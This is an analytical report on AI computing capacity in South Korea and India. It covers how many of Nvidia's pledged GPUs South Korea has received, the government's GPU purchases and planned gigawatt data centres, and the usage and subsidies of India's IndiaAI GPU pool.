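In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea more than 260,000 GPUs. Thirteen months later, the government has publicly confirmed only about 10,000 as running, all of which it paid for. More are arriving or on order, but most of the total is meant for four companies that have disclosed little about what they have received.

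### What Nvidia agreed to

Nvidia announced the plan on 31 October 2025. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the government were to get about 50,000 GPUs each, and Naver about 60,000. Nvidia didn't disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea's Biggest Companies* (2025).

The buyers were at different stages. Nvidia said Samsung was "building" a site with over 50,000 GPUs, SK was "designing" one that could hold that many, and Naver "plans to deploy" its 60,000. Nvidia included the usual legal notice that such statements are not guarantees. The announcement is best understood as a supply plan that each buyer would have to turn into its own orders.

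Four weeks later, on 27 November, the science ministry held the first meeting of a working group where executives from Samsung, SK Telecom, Hyundai and Naver compared their strategies for acquiring the chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government, Samsung, Hyundai Motor, SKT, and Naver Launch "GPU Working Group"*. The ministry still had to draw up a national implementation plan.

The government's target of 50,000 GPUs predated Nvidia's promise. In August 2025, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary committee that the government would secure that many by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyunghoon*. Nvidia's promise made that supply more certain, but it added at most 210,000 GPUs to what South Korea was already planning to buy.

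Nvidia gave no overall deadline, and press reports differ. CRN Asia's *Why is Nvidia betting big on South Korea with 260,000 GPU deployments* forecast that all the chips would be in place by late 2027, while Daum's *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea's AI ambitions* described a rollout from 2026 to 2030. The later date is more plausible because SK planned to finish only the first phase of its site in late 2027, according to a separate announcement by Nvidia (2025), and the government's target still runs to 2030.

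### The government's direct purchases

The government plans to buy 35,000 of its 50,000 GPUs directly and obtain the other 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center. In a direct purchase, the ministry pays cloud companies to buy, install and run the chips. It has made two large purchases so far. The cloud companies have received the chips from the 2025 purchase, and those from the 2026 purchase have begun to arrive.

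| Cloud company | 2025 purchase (delivered) | 2026 purchase (ordered, arriving) |
|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | – |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 3,112 B300 and 1,008 Rubin |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | – |
| Samsung SDS | – | 2,016 B300 and 1,008 Rubin |
| Elice Group | – | 2,560 B300 |
| Total | 13,136 | 9,704 |

The first purchase cost about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion), according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). The chips arrived in December 2025 (Tsai and Ke, *South Korea receives first 13,000 Nvidia GPUs*). On 9 November 2026 the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 supplementary budget were in use (CNA, *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies*, 2026). He probably meant the public share of 10,456 chips.

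The ministry planned to start services on the second purchase's B300s by the end of 2026 and on its Rubins in the first half of 2027, according to Digital Today. Bae told reporters in June that the Rubins would probably be a little late. The first of them had reached South Korea by 26 November, according to Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026), but customers aren't due to use them until 2027.

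These chips are split among five operators, and then among the users on each operator's system. The ministry has set aside all the Rubins and 4,360 of the B300s for the national model teams, government AI projects, companies, universities and research institutes. The cloud companies can use the other B300s for their own business. Naver Cloud, for example, can use 1,576 of its 4,120 chips itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*.

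### Why 35,000 GPUs can mean fewer chips

On 13 November 2026 Bae said that the government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs and that the other 14,000 would arrive by early 2027. These figures are B200-equivalents, not physical chips, according to 안 (2026) in the iNews24 article *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*. The 2025 purchase can account for at most 13,136 of the 21,000, and the rest are probably B300s from the second purchase. Bae didn't say how many were already running.

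The ministry estimates that the 9,704 chips in the second purchase are equivalent to about 19,000 B200s. Comparing the chips' peak speeds with 4-bit numbers gives a similar total, about 18,600, because in that format a B300 is about 1.5 times as fast as a B200 and a Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast in training. Such low precision works well for inference but only for some of the arithmetic in training. With 16-bit numbers, a B300 is about as fast as a B200 and a Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast, so the purchase would be equivalent to only about 11,000 B200s.

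The two purchases total 22,840 physical chips. If the ministry treats the slower H200s as full B200s, those chips would count as about 32,000 on its scale, close to its target of 35,000.

Nvidia promised 260,000 GPUs, but the ministry counts GPU equivalents, which measure computing power. Adding the ministry's figure to the companies' chip counts would mix two units. The ministry's measure is still reasonable, since a university should prefer one Rubin to two B200s.

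Newer chips also haven't made the government's computing cheaper. The second purchase cost 2.08 trillion won (about $1.5 billion), partly because memory and storage had become more expensive. The cost per chip was roughly 214 million won, up from 111 million in 2025. Per B200-equivalent, it was about 110 million won ($80,000) both times, even on the ministry's generous scale. The budgets also cover installation and services, so they don't show exactly what Nvidia charges. Some of the extra money presumably went back to South Korea, since Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory.

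The ministry may buy more GPUs in 2027. In July it was discussing a budget of about 4 trillion won for 10,000 Rubins, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*, a report in the Electronic Times. An official said that neither the number nor the budget was settled. An industry source in the report doubted that South Korean data centres would have room for so many new chips by then.

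### The National AI Computing Center

The remaining 15,000 GPUs are due by 2028 and depend on a building that is still in early construction. Work began on 3 August 2026 at a data-centre park in Haenam, a county at the south-western tip of the country, where the operators hope to use local renewable energy.

After two tenders failed, the ministry reopened the competition in September 2025 with a smaller public stake. A consortium led by Samsung SDS was the only bidder. Kim reports that the shareholders put in 400 billion won (about $300 million), including 116 billion from public institutions. The project should cost about 2.5 trillion won, so the company still has to raise most of the money.

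At the groundbreaking, the ministry described the 15,000 GPUs as a target from the original plan and said it was hard to be definite about the final scale, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). Samsung SDS had based its bid on B200s, but the ministry wants the most suitable recent chips available at the time of purchase. It did not rule out chips from AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, with which it has signed a cooperation agreement.

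The centre's budget suggests that it will hold fewer than 15,000 chips if it buys the newest ones. The ministry's plan for 2027 implies a price of about 400 million won per Rubin, so 15,000 of them would cost 6 trillion won, more than twice the budget for the whole project. About 4,300 Rubins would match 15,000 B200s on the ministry's scale. They would cost around 1.7 trillion won, which is within the budget, and officials could still say they had met the target.

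These GPUs also aren't fully the government's, because private shareholders own most of the company. In August, the public and private shares of the computing time were still undecided. The ministry was considering giving priority to government projects and research, which would help public users but wouldn't give the state ownership of the chips.

### What Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver have received

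There appears to be no public count of the GPUs delivered to any of the four companies under the agreement. They may have received some, as all four were already using Nvidia chips before October 2025 and have little reason to announce each shipment. But their published plans suggest that most of the 210,000 GPUs have yet to arrive.

SK has the clearest plans. About 2,000 of its GPUs are for a cloud service for manufacturers, and some of the rest are for a data centre in Ulsan due by 2027, according to Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea's AI future with 260,000 Blackwell processors*. Hyundai's 50,000 Blackwells are part of a plan with the government to invest about $3 billion in physical AI, including regional data centres.

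In June 2026 Naver agreed with Nvidia to expand its Sejong data centre, starting at 55 megawatts (Nvidia, 2026), and in July the two companies raised the plan to roughly 100,000 Rubin GPUs. Neither has made clear whether that number includes the 60,000 GPUs promised in 2025, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

South Korea has not yet received all 260,000 GPUs, although it is sometimes credited with having them. Huang may have contributed to the confusion. According to Dataconomy, a presidential aide said Huang had told a closed meeting that "Korea's total of 300,000 now puts it in third place globally". That total makes sense only as a count of promised chips, because the government's first shipment hadn't arrived yet.

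The ministry's figures show that not all 260,000 GPUs have been deployed. Ko (2026) reported in *Bae Kyung-hoon meets Jensen Huang, pushes for 260,000 GPUs* that Bae was still pressing Huang for smooth delivery in June 2026. In November the government had only about 21,000 of its own 50,000, even counted in B200-equivalents. That is about 8 per cent of the national total, and the government's share is the only part with a public record of progress.

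### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after Nvidia's board began investigating a scandal over his private life. The board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Huang's departure mattered in Seoul because he had dealt with the country's leaders in person. After meeting him in June, Bae told reporters that South Korea would get top priority for Rubin GPUs, according to Digital Today.

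Two days after the resignation, Elon Musk, whose companies are large Nvidia customers, wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that some would be lost. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reports that Musk also shared a summary of interviews in which Huang said Nvidia had no formal contract with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

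But TSMC is Nvidia's supplier, and an informal deal with it shows little about how Nvidia sells to South Korea. The risk to South Korea would be indirect. If TSMC supplied fewer chips, Nvidia would have fewer to sell, and buyers with firm orders would have the best claim to them.

The government is in that position for its direct purchases. Three days before Huang resigned, Ryu told parliament that the GPUs for 2026 were under contract and should be in use before the end of the year, according to iFeng's *韩国科技副部长：黄仁勋事件不会影响英伟达GPU交付* (2026). Rubins had reached South Korea by 26 November, so deliveries continued after Huang left.

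The companies' 210,000 GPUs are harder to judge. On 13 November Ryu held an emergency meeting with Nvidia's South Korean office, which said the company had made the commitment, not Huang personally. The ministry saw no need for a task force, according to *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"* (안, 2026). Nvidia also agreed to continue its other projects in the country, including work to connect South Korean AI chips to its own systems through NVLink.

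This was useful reassurance, but Nvidia confirmed a plan without publishing any orders. In 2025, it had promised "over" 260,000 GPUs. The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) described the commitment as "up to" 260,000, which is slightly weaker, though that may only be the reporter's phrasing. An industry official told Nam that verbal commitments might need a review to make sure they led to deliveries.

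Naver has the most tangible sign of Nvidia's commitment. On 6 November, less than a week before Huang resigned, Nvidia paid 1.34 trillion won (about $1 billion) for new shares that gave it 4.13 per cent of the company. Nvidia now has a financial interest in Naver's data-centre business, and Naver has more money to spend on GPUs. At the average cost of the government's 2026 purchase, the investment would pay for about 6,000 of Naver's 60,000 GPUs. It doesn't guarantee delivery of the other 54,000, but Nvidia would harm its own investment by failing to supply them.

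Delay is probably the greater danger. Nvidia can sell its GPUs elsewhere, and a South Korean company that hasn't placed an order or prepared a building could lose its place to a US lab. That was also true under Huang, but he had made personal promises to South Korea and could have moved its orders forward. Kress, or her permanent successor, may feel less bound by his promises.

### The largest number on one site

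The ministry and the companies don't publish GPU counts by site, so we infer the largest installation from the purchases. The best-documented candidate is NHN Cloud, with 7,656 B200s delivered. That is nearly twice the number of Blackwells in SoftBank's largest known cluster and about 8 per cent of the number that trained Astra. But NHN Cloud may have divided the chips between buildings or networks, so this purchase put at most 7,656 in one place.

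KISTI, a public research institute, may have slightly more GPUs in a single machine. Its Hangang supercomputer, which was due to open in 2026, was designed with 8,496 GPUs of the H100's generation. These are much slower than NHN Cloud's B200s, and together they would have less than half the B200s' total computing power.

Based on public evidence, the most GPUs that any South Korean owner or operator has on one site today is roughly 8,000. Samsung or Naver could have more without having said so.

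## South Korea's planned gigawatt data centres

The largest known GPU installation in South Korea has about 8,000 chips, but the government wants sites that could hold hundreds of thousands. On 29 June 2026 it announced a plan for 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by 2029 and 18.4 GW by 2035. For comparison, the largest US site now running uses about 1 GW for computing. In early December none of the 8.4 GW was running, and construction had clearly started on only about 0.2 GW.

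### The June plan and SK Telecom's 15 gigawatts

Three companies are to build the first 8.4 GW: SK (5 GW), the energy and construction group GS (2.4 GW), and Naver (1 GW). According to *정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차* (박, 2026), this should cost about 550 trillion won ($410 billion), which the companies will provide themselves or raise from investors.

The state's main job is to help the companies get electricity and permits. *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) reports that the state promised at least 8 GW of power for sites outside the Seoul area, faster grid assessments and a special electricity tariff. The science ministry was also considering some financial support in the 2027 budget.

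A week later SK Telecom (2026) announced that it would pursue up to 15 GW. The government's 18.4 GW already includes this, and the rest is GS's 2.4 GW and Naver's 1 GW. SK is therefore to build everything the plan adds after 2029.

By the companies' own dates, the planned 8.4 GW will not be ready by 2029. GS now expects to have only half of its 2.4 GW by then. SK Telecom will start up its first 5 GW in stages "from 2029", according to its announcement in Thailand Business News' *SK Telecom Pursues 15GW AI Data Center Buildout*. The government's plan has all 5 GW ready by that year.

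| Site | Builder and partners | First stages | Full plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan | SK, Amazon Web Services | 40 MW in late 2027, 103 MW by February 2029 | 1 GW | Under construction |
| Sejong | Naver, Nvidia, Brookfield | 55 MW in early 2027, 200 MW by 2028 | 1 GW | Funding agreed for 200 MW |
| Donghae | GS | 100 MW in early 2028 | 1.2 GW in 2029, 2.4 GW in 2030 | Construction started on 100 MW |
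| South-west, centre, Daegu and North Gyeongsang | SK | No dates for individual sites | 4 GW | Announced |

If everything in the third column opens on time, the three sites will have about 400 MW by February 2029, roughly a twentieth of the 8.4 GW.

### Ulsan and Sejong

SK's site at Ulsan, an industrial port in the south-east, is the furthest along. SK broke ground there in August 2025 with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The schedule in the table comes from The Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build 100 MW Data Center in Ulsan*, which reported that the site would hold about 60,000 GPUs. That number dates from June 2025 and may well change, especially because AWS also designs its own AI chips.

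SK wants to expand the Ulsan data centre to 1 GW. In September its chairman, Chey Tae-won, told reporters that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). He was describing a planned expansion that SK was still discussing with global technology companies. Only the first 40 MW or so is due to enter service in 2027, although BTW Media reports that date for a 1 GW facility.

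Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025) says the deal secures "data sovereignty" for South Korean foundation models. The deal may keep their training data in the country, but AWS is a US company, and US law can require it to hand over data it stores abroad.

Naver's first stage at Sejong, in central South Korea, is smaller, but Naver has settled more of the details. It already runs a data centre there and plans to add 55 MW of AI capacity in the first half of 2027, reaching 200 MW by 2028. In July it agreed on funding for the $10 billion project. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, will provide up to $9 billion and Nvidia $1 billion, according to AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory*.

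The 200 MW would power the roughly 100,000 Rubin GPUs that Naver has announced. But Nvidia (2026) calls the site "multi-tenant", meaning several customers will rent parts of it. Brookfield will presumably want steady rent on its $9 billion, so Naver would find it expensive to clear the site for one large training run. Naver hasn't given a date for the other 800 MW of its share of the government's plan.

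### Donghae

GS's project at Donghae, on the east coast, was the first of the June plan's gigawatt-scale projects to break ground, on 28 November. President Lee attended the groundbreaking and called the AI race "a silent war at the national level", according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026).

The ceremony marked the start of a 1.2 GW first phase, but so far GS is building only a 100 MW block, which has its building and power permits. *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도* (장, 2026) reports that GS will build 700 MW of the phase on an industrial estate and the other 500 MW on additional land.

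When GS broke ground, it had not named a power source, a tenant, a chip supplier or a lender, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). It had signed preliminary agreements with companies including LS Electric, the steelmaker POSCO and LG Uplus. These cover design, operations and equipment for the building, so they don't show whose chips the data centre will use.

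Even the site's size is uncertain. GS's data-centre subsidiary describes 100 MW, 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW as planning figures and doesn't say whether they refer to the electricity supply or the power available for computing. If 1.2 GW is the total supply, and cooling and other equipment need a quarter as much power as the computers, about 960 MW would be left for computing.

The timetable has also slipped. In June, GS planned to finish the first phase in 2028 and the second in 2029 (Han 2026, *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort*). Press reports still gave 2028 for the first phase in mid-September, but by late November both dates were a year later. Even with the delay, GS would have to add 1.1 GW in about eighteen months after opening the first block. US developers have built nearly that fast, but they usually had a customer before they began the main construction.

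### SK's other four gigawatts

SK plans another 1 GW in Honam, in the south-west, 1 GW in the centre of the country, and 2 GW in Daegu and North Gyeongsang. Chey said in June that SK would build its first 5 GW where it had already secured land and power. But SK evidently still has a lot of this work to do, since SK Telecom later set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, whose tasks include securing sites and building substations and power lines (Telecompaper, *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*).

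OpenAI is the most likely foreign partner in the south-west. In October 2025 President Lee and Sam Altman reached tentative agreements for two data centres, one with SK and one with Samsung. *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea* (Son, 2025) describes both as outside the capital region. SK's was meant for South Jeolla, part of Honam. It isn't clear whether that project is now part of SK's 1 GW there, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have committed publicly to a gigawatt.

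SK Telecom also has an agreement with Nvidia for a gigawatt-scale AI cloud, with the first site due in 2027, according to 新浪网's *SK电讯携手英伟达打造吉瓦级AI云，首座AI工厂2027年投运* (2026). The cloud may share sites with the June plan, so we can't count it as extra capacity.

Samsung's much smaller project at Gumi, in North Gyeongsang, is not part of the 8.4 GW. Samsung SDS began construction on 2 November and plans to finish 60 MW by the end of 2028, with room to double that capacity (Nam (2026), in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*). Unlike GS, Samsung SDS has obvious first customers, because other Samsung companies will use the site for manufacturing and robotics.

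### Electricity and the grid

The June plan goes far beyond what South Korea's electricity planners expected. The long-term plan the government adopted in 2025 forecast that data centres would use 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2038, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh*. If 8.4 GW of new sites ran at 80 per cent of their capacity, they would use about 59 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of South Korea's current electricity use.

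Part of the difficulty is transmission. The east coast has large nuclear and coal plants, but the lines to the Seoul area can't carry all the power they can generate, so some plants have to limit their output. A new high-voltage line from the coast to Singapyeong, near Seoul, should help, but it is years late. A notice from the climate and energy ministry, 기후에너지환경부 (2026), lists changes to the line's plans as recent as June 2026.

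This shortage of transmission lines makes Donghae a better site, because a data centre beside the power plants could use electricity that can't reach Seoul. GS has a coal plant of about 1.2 GW in the city, but most South Korean generators have to sell through the national market, so GS can't just supply its data centre directly from the plant. *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* (이, 2026) discusses a special contract that could solve this by letting plants held back by the grid sell directly to a nearby customer.

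Coal power might deter US tenants that have promised to use clean energy. The data centre would also need the grid whenever the plant stopped for repairs.

For now Gangwon, the province that includes Donghae, proposes to supply the site with power in stages from two local substations. In September it signed a memorandum with KEPCO, the state-controlled electricity company, on expanding the grid. *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026) calls power the biggest obstacle to attracting data centres. The memorandum commits both parties to cooperate on permits and local consent, but GS still needs a date when it can draw 1.2 GW.

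Large new electricity users in South Korea have to pass an assessment of their effect on the grid. GS completed one within about three months of its July agreement with the province, which suggests that the government kept its promise of faster approval. On 20 November the science ministry proposed exempting data centres of up to 50 MW outside the capital region from the assessment, according to Voltgrid News.

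That exemption would do little for the gigawatt plans. GS's first block is twice the 50 MW limit, and Naver's 55 MW first stage is slightly over it. The change would mostly help smaller sites, which suit inference well. It could also tempt developers to split a large project into 50 MW pieces, leaving the grid to carry a combined load that nobody had assessed.

The longer-term remedy is a 15-year programme of new lines and substations costing 72.8 trillion won (about $54 billion), described in The Asia Business Daily's *Even an Oversupply of GPUs Is Useless Without Power*. That cost is only 13 per cent of what the companies are supposed to spend on data centres by 2029. KEPCO is deeply in debt and may still struggle to pay for the programme, but local opposition and slow permits are probably bigger obstacles. At Donghae, GS has already rerouted an underground cable around a traditional market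 after consulting residents.

### Who will pay

GS estimates that the first phase will cost 15 trillion won ($11 billion), excluding GPUs. It plans to provide 20 per cent of this as equity and raise the rest through project finance (김, 2026, *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수*). Project finance lenders rely on the project's own income for repayment, so they normally want a long lease with a reliable tenant. Until GS finds a tenant, it will probably struggle to borrow enough for the whole phase.

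Facilities for the full 2.4 GW would cost 30 trillion won, but GPUs, memory and other equipment could raise the total to 120 trillion won ($90 billion). Equipment would then make up three-quarters of the cost. If the tenant buys it, as large US companies often do, GS will be a landlord, and the tenant will decide which chips to install and what to run on them.

SK has committed even less relative to its plans. It estimates that 1 GW costs about 70 trillion won, so its first 5 GW would cost about 350 trillion. SK Telecom's board has approved 750 billion won for SK Hyper through 2030, or about 0.2 per cent of that cost. In October, SK Hyper was still discussing its first round of outside funding with technology companies and investors, according to EconoTimes' *SK Hyper Seeks Outside Funding for Five-Gigawatt Data Center Phase* (2026).

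EconoTimes puts the cost of the 5 GW at $350 billion, or about 470 trillion won. That is about a third more than SK's estimate of 350 trillion won, so either the estimate has risen or someone has confused dollars with won. A mix-up seems more likely, because 350 trillion won for SK, 120 trillion for GS and about 70 trillion for Naver add up to nearly the government's total of 550 trillion.

At the forum where he talked about Ulsan's expansion, Chey said he was worried about "huge investments" without much return and that the industry needed better business models.

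The special electricity tariff probably won't decide whether these sites make money. Large industrial users in South Korea pay around 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 8 cents in the United States. For a site using 1 GW all year, the difference is about $440 million. But if SK's figure of 70 trillion won for the site is right, depreciation over five years would be more than $10 billion a year. A US company short of computing power would care more about how soon it could get a grid connection than about the tariff.

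### The politics of location

The government wants to put the new data centres outside the Seoul area, partly to relieve the grid and to bring investment to poorer regions. The south-west is a strong candidate on both counts, since it has lacked major industrial hubs and S&P Global expects it to have a large surplus of renewable power (Won 2026, *Regional dynamics drive South Korea's power market shift*). Yet Honam, the south-western region, is due to get only 1 GW of the first 8.4 GW, while Gangwon gets 2.4 GW and the south-east, including Daegu and North Gyeongsang, gets 3 GW.

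The open political argument has mostly been about chip factories. Earlier in 2026, politicians from Honam, in the south-west, called on the government to move a huge chip complex planned at Yongin, near Seoul, to their region. In June Samsung and SK Hynix announced a separate 800 trillion won chipmaking hub in the south-west, according to PBS News' *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026). That may have made it easier for Honam to accept a small share of the data centres. But chip factories, like data centres, run day and night, so the two could compete for the region's power, especially after dark, when its solar farms produce nothing.

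Weeks before the June plan, SK's intention to build an AI data centre in Japan raised questions about whether it was neglecting the government's push for investment at home (Nam, 2026, *SK to build AI data center in Japan amid gov't push*). SK therefore had a political incentive to announce a very large domestic figure, which is another reason to give more weight to contracts than to announced totals.

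### Who the capacity is for

Much of the capacity seems meant for foreign companies or their customers. AWS is SK's partner at Ulsan, and Naver is expanding to serve both South Korean and US AI companies. When GS's construction company signed an agreement with LS Electric in August, they said they would prepare together for the design requirements of customers such as global technology companies (김 (2026), in *GS건설, LS일렉과 AI 데이터센터 '직류배전' 협약*). President Lee said at Donghae that the site would help attract "early investment from global companies".

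If a US lab rented most of Donghae, even a frontier training run there would not improve a South Korean team's chances of doing one. A cloud company such as AWS would be a slightly better tenant for domestic developers, since they could rent its GPUs, though they would have to compete with its other customers.

The government's description of the plan suggests a focus on inference. It calls the data centres "token factories", which would produce AI output, and it wants South Korean companies such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions to supply chips for the inference market. It also hopes to make AI affordable for every citizen.

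The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that each gigawatt could produce up to 400 trillion tokens. Han's report doesn't give a time period, but Bae probably meant per day. With as many GPUs per gigawatt as Naver's site, that would be about 9,000 tokens a second per GPU, which is plausible for a small or medium-sized model. The full 8.4 GW could produce about 65 million tokens a day for every person in South Korea. The country would struggle to use that much even if most people had several AI agents working for them, so the companies would need customers abroad.

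Exporting AI services could be a good business even without a South Korean frontier model. Naver, which already hopes to serve customers in Southeast Asia, could run open models for companies there. But the government may have to be careful about how it helps. Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026) notes that Washington is scrutinising state support for South Korean exports. The US Commerce Department has already treated cheap South Korean electricity as a subsidy to steelmakers, although the resulting duties apply to goods and wouldn't automatically extend to AI services.

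The government could still reserve some capacity for domestic training. It controls much of what the builders need, including grid connections, permits and the special tariff. In return, it could ask for the right to rent a large block of capacity on one network for several months at a price agreed in advance. None of the three companies appears to have announced such a right. GS could most easily include one now, before it signs a lease, because a tenant that had already paid for the whole site would want compensation for giving up part of it.

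## India's subsidised GPU pool and the private data centres around it

India's government subsidises time on about 45,000 AI chips, roughly twice as many as South Korea's government has ordered. Fourteen companies supply them, and much of the capacity has stood idle. The largest recorded allocation to a single user is 4,096 H100s. Indian and US companies are planning sites that could hold a far larger cluster, but mostly for their own use or for paying customers.

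### How the subsidy works

The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of ₹104 billion (10,372 crore rupees). To join its pool, companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip they can supply, and the lowest bid becomes the price for that type. Other bidders can join if they match that price, and they stay on the approved list for 36 months, according to NeGD (2025), an IT ministry agency.

Users apply through an online portal that IndiaAI, the body in charge of the mission, runs for the government. They log in with a government digital identity, prove they are eligible and submit a project proposal with a cost estimate. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for about 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month. Successful applicants then have 30 days to start.

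The mission normally pays up to 40 per cent of the bill, and the user pays the provider the rest. A person familiar with the scheme said that the state covers the whole computing bill for developers of foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. But the subsidy recorded for Sarvam, the largest of these developers, was 40 per cent.

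Ministers usually quote a price of ₹65 (about 70 US cents) per GPU-hour, which is an average across chips that differ greatly in speed. The lowest bid for the fastest version of the H100 was ₹153, according to veda.ng, a website that has compared the mission's official figures. Subtracting 40 per cent gives the ₹92 that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, quoted to parliament in July 2025. With the same reduction, a B200 would cost a user about ₹194, three times the ₹65 average.

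These prices are still low. In the first round of bidding, one company offered a type of H100 for ₹140 an hour against a market price of ₹456, according to price tables from the government's press office, PIB. The tables also list an eight-GPU H100 server from Locuz at ₹9,966 an hour, or nearly ₹1,250 per GPU, but few users would choose it over the cheaper listings.

### What is in the pool

In March 2026 a junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs (IANS, 2026). By May, IndiaAI's table of providers added up to 45,081 chips. Both figures cover chips that companies have offered, which may or may not be running.

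| Provider | Chips listed | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 17,408 | 8,192 H100, 8,192 B200, 1,024 L40S |
| Ishan Infotech, with Google Cloud | 5,552 | 4,548 Google Trillium |
| Locuz | 4,400 | 2,000 H100, 2,100 H200 |
| Sify, with Google Cloud | 3,504 | 1,200 H200, 1,000 Trillium, 1,000 L4 |
| E2E Networks | 3,401 | 2,304 H200, 716 H100 |
| Vensysco | 2,400 | 2,000 H100 |
| Eight others | 8,416 | Mixed, 1,000 to 1,232 chips each |

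About 7,000 of the chips are AI processors from Google, Amazon and Intel rather than GPUs. Another 3,600 are Nvidia L4 and L40S GPUs, which are better suited to inference than to large training runs. That leaves 32,604 H100s, H200s and B200s, the types that matter most for training. Together they have about as much computing power as 45,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of OpenAI's site at Abilene.

US companies seem to run much of this capacity. Ishan and Sify offer theirs through Google Cloud. Four others, including Locuz and Vensysco, list Trainium and Inferentia chips, which Amazon rents through its own cloud, so they are probably reselling Amazon's capacity. These six companies account for 17,856 chips, or 40 per cent of the pool. The subsidy makes the chips cheaper for Indian users but doesn't give India much more control over them.

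*10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* (Agrawal, 2025) reports that providers already had more than 10,000 of the roughly 14,000 GPUs in the pool's first round. The programme changed who could afford to use those chips, but including them in the pool did not increase India's total computing capacity.

### From listed chips to working ones

The latest public count of installed chips is well over a year old. By June 2025 the providers had installed about 17,300, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Yotta had installed half the chips it had promised. Jio, the telecoms arm of the conglomerate Reliance, was still buying its chips.

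Fewer GPUs are in use than have been committed to the IndiaAI mission. In a letter to providers reported by the Economic Times, IndiaAI counted 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 in use, or 22 per cent of those committed. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) gave a similar share in March and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) put the number in use in February at 15,114. That is closer to the number assigned, so it may include GPUs that users had reserved but hadn't started using.

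The Takshashila Institution argues that the government has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one. Researchers, for example, need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, which excludes many people at the start of their careers. The institution would rather the government gave users vouchers that they could spend immediately on any cloud that met common technical standards. In return, users would have to publish their models and data.

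Vouchers would save time, but money would still be a problem. A start-up that rented 256 H100s for three months would owe about ₹52 million (over $500,000) after the 40 per cent subsidy. Many start-ups don't need to train a model. According to a consultant quoted by Business Standard (2026), training still takes about 80 per cent of the GPU-hours, but more than 60 per cent of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference.

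### How many hours the government has approved

On 6 August 2026 Prasada gave parliament the same totals that Vaishnaw had given in July: 237 approved projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). In March there were 190 projects, 78 belonging to government bodies and 27 to academics.

The ministry's total for GPU-hours can't be complete, because two allocations alone add up to more than three times as much. The start-up Gnani.ai was due to receive 13 million GPU-hours over 360 days, according to siliconindia. Sarvam was to have 4,096 H100s for six months, which comes to about 18 million more.

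The subsidy figures also imply more GPU-hours than the ministry's total. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* reports that the mission has allocated about ₹13.3 billion in subsidies. That would buy 41 million GPU-hours even if it all went to B200s, the most expensive of the common chips, at the full ₹323 an hour. The ministry's total probably leaves out the developers of foundation models, who use the most computing.

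### The largest block

Sarvam's 4,096 H100s came from Yotta. They were 93 per cent of the 4,423 GPUs that the mission had allocated at the time, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. The government was therefore willing from the start to concentrate its support on one developer.

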